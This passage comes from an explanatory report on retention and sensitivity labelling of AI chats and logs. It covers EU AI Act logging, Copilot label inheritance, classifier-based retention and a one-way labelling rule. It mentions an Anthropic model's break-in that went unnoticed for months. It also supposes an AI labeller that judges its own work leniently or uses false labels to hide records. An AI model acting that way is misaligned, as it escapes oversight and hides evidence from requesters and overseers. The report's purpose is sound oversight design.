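The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some uses. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows other law, "in particular" data protection law, to override the minimum. An organisation can't shorten the period just because its own model classifies a log as unimportant.

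The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. One reason it gives is that late technical standards had made compliance more costly than expected. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

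Article 12 calls for logs of events that help people identify risks, monitor the system or notice substantial modifications. It does not expressly require the full prompt, the full answer or any record of what an official did with the answer. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A benefits system might therefore log only a time, a case number and an error code, which would do little to explain why it rejected a family's claim.

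Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, have a list of minimum contents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these logs to contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include the image of someone on the watchlist whom the system fails to recognise.

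Six months can also be too short. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August. If a deployer deleted logs at the six-month minimum, an investigator who learned of a similar incident that late might find no record of it. The EU's AI Office will be able to order some operators to retain data and documents, much like a legal hold, but such an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

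### Labels that pass from a source to an AI draft

Workplace software can also set a label by tracing where the text came from. When Microsoft's Copilot assistant drafts a document from a file with a sensitivity label, the draft inherits that label. If it uses several files, the draft takes the label that the organisation has ranked highest. In symbols, if the sources have labels *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

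label of the draft = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).

A draft based on a public report and a confidential tenants' file is therefore confidential, even if the model classifies its own wording as harmless. Administrators define the labels and their ranking, and a user can usually replace an inherited label. The rule sets only the draft's sensitivity, so the organisation needs another way to decide when to delete it.

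Inheritance works only if someone has labelled the source. If the housing official pastes a tenant's complaint from an unlabelled email, the draft will contain details of the child's asthma but inherit no label. The rule can also miss information that becomes sensitive only when combined, such as a list of empty homes and a list of their alarm codes.

Its main cost is too many high labels, because one harmless sentence from a confidential file can restrict a whole document. Suppose 5% of an organisation's documents are confidential and each AI draft uses five documents chosen at random. The share of drafts that inherit the label is

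1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

If staff then base each new draft on five of those drafts, about 72% of the new drafts will be confidential. Staff on real projects don't choose their sources at random, but the confidential label will still tend to spread unless somebody lowers it.

The software also has to enforce the labels. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite a policy the organisation had set to block this. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Microsoft confirmed the problem, which was first detected on 21 January. Inboxes were unaffected, but threads in the other two folders may have included incoming messages, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft told DIGIT that it had deployed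 a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

The emails were in the users' own folders, so these reports are not evidence that colleagues or outsiders read them. The fault was in the control that should have stopped Copilot from reading the emails, so the reports don't show that inheritance failed either, but inheritance depends on the same kind of software check. In May 2026, one Outlook user complained on a Microsoft forum that whether Copilot's drafts got a label depended on which button inserted the text, and added that colleagues did not have the problem (이경인, 2026, *New Outlook + Copilot draft*). An organisation could detect such faults by regularly asking the assistant to use a few dummy files with known labels.

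### Conversations that a safety classifier flags

AI companies also keep some conversations longer because a separate classifier has flagged them as possible misuse. Under its consumer terms in late 2025, Anthropic normally removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. If a classifier flagged a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. At that time, OpenAI monitored business customers' programs for abuse and by default kept the logs it used for this for up to 30 days. A company can change these periods by revising its policy or agreeing different terms with a customer, so a public body should rely on its own contract, not a published default.

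This is separate labelling, so the assistant can't shorten the period by calling its own answer routine.

The burden falls mainly on users whose conversations the classifier flags by mistake. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the policy, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, then for every flagged conversation that broke the policy, the company will also keep about 11 that didn't for longer.

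If Anthropic deletes the text of a conversation after two years but keeps the score for seven, nobody can check the score against the conversation for the last five. A user who disputed the flag in year three would have only their own copy to rely on, if they had one.

Safety flags are also a poor substitute for a retention schedule because they identify dangerous requests, not records that need to be kept. A safety classifier would probably not have flagged the Washington employee who asked ChatGPT for contract terms that would exclude a vendor, but it might well flag a health official's legitimate questions about a poison. A public body that relied on such flags could keep the health official's chat for two years and lose the employee's within a month.

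### Keeping everything or deleting on schedule

Each of these rules leaves the organisation to choose a retention period. A large store of conversations is a risk in itself, which is a reason not to keep everything, even though that would be the simplest choice. If an agency's staff have 10,000 AI chats a day, it will hold about 300,000 at any time under a 30-day rule, 1.8 million under a six-month rule and 25.6 million under a seven-year rule. A single break-in could expose about 85 times as many chats under the seven-year rule as under the 30-day rule. Those chats would include tenants' medical details and officials' half-formed ideas, and the agency would have to search them all whenever someone made a broad request.

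Some agencies objected to Capstone's original rule that they transfer permanent email to the National Archives after 15 years, because the email contained sensitive or personal information. In *More flexibility for managing permanent email under GRS 6.1!* (2016), the National Archives responded by letting agencies wait up to 25 years. The June 2026 draft would make 25 years the standard, with an option of 30. By then, many of the grounds for restricting access will have lapsed, including the deliberative process privilege.

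The opposite policy is to delete routinely. Under "defensible deletion", an organisation deletes email from accounts after a set period and relies on staff to move important messages into a records system first. Lappin, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *The defensible deletion of government email*, argue that this best describes the policy of the UK's National Archives. King County's 30-day rule for Copilot chats works the same way.

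Its weakness is that it relies on staff to file records. Lappin (2013) describes an international institution with committed records staff and more than 15 years' experience of an electronic records system. That system held only 4% of the institution's stored data, while email took up 63%. Storage is a crude measure, since attachments are large and much email is trivial. The larger problem, in Lappin's view, is that the files were incomplete, because filing depended on each employee's workload and motivation. If the institution had deleted email on schedule, it would have lost any records that staff had forgotten to file.

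Most of the privacy objection to retention concerns who can see the records, and an organisation can restrict access without deleting anything. Deletion is the only complete protection against a break-in, but it permanently removes evidence, including evidence that would help a tenant whose data the organisation had misused. This favours a minimum retention period long enough for problems to come to light, with tight limits on access in the meantime. The Copilot fault shows that such limits can fail, so there is still a case for deleting trivial chats once the period ends.

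### A model that can only add protection

An organisation can combine a fixed rule with a model's judgement by allowing the model to change the result in one direction only. The model may lengthen retention or raise sensitivity, but it may not do the reverse:

final retention = max(period set by the rule, period proposed by the model)

final sensitivity = max(label set by the rule, label proposed by the model).

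The Capstone schedule already lets agencies keep temporary email beyond the minimum period without asking, and mark individual messages from a junior account as permanent, but they need approval for any shorter period. Applying the same rule to an AI labeller would not make its labels correct, but it would limit the damage if the labeller judged its own work leniently or used a false label to hide something.

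| Model's error | Result under the one-way rule |
|---|---|
| Marks evidence of a decision for early deletion | The organisation keeps it for the minimum period |
| Fails to notice that a chat needs longer retention | The organisation deletes it when the minimum ends |
| Marks a draft from a confidential file as harmless | The draft keeps the inherited label |
| Misses a private detail from an unlabelled source | The draft stays unlabelled |
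| Marks a harmless chat as confidential | The chat becomes confidential |

The last row allows excess withholding, because a model could mark every chat confidential without breaking the rule. Longer retention helps requesters by keeping a chat available, but a higher sensitivity label may keep it out of search results or prompt an official to refuse to release it.

A minimum retention period of several years would have saved Google employees' chats from deletion after 24 hours. But the rule would have allowed every needless privilege label on their emails, because each one added protection. An operator could exploit the same gap by telling a labeller to raise the sensitivity of anything "reputationally significant", and the software would carry out the instruction.

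Even without such an instruction, errors accumulate if the organisation labels its chats repeatedly. Suppose a labeller checks 9,800 harmless chats every month and each time wrongly raises 2% of those it has not already raised. After a year, the share with a wrongly raised label is

1 − 0.98¹² = 22%,

or about 2,100 chats. A labeller that could also lower labels would correct some of these mistakes at the next check, but the one-way rule makes each of them stick.

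The organisation therefore needs a way to lower labels. A raised label could expire after 90 days unless a person confirms it, and the chat would then return to the label set by the original rule. A separate labeller could also recommend a lower label, and a records officer would decide whether to apply it. When someone requests records, staff could search every chat regardless of its sensitivity label and decide on exemptions passage by passage. A mistaken "confidential" label would then delay the chat's release but not hide that the chat exists.
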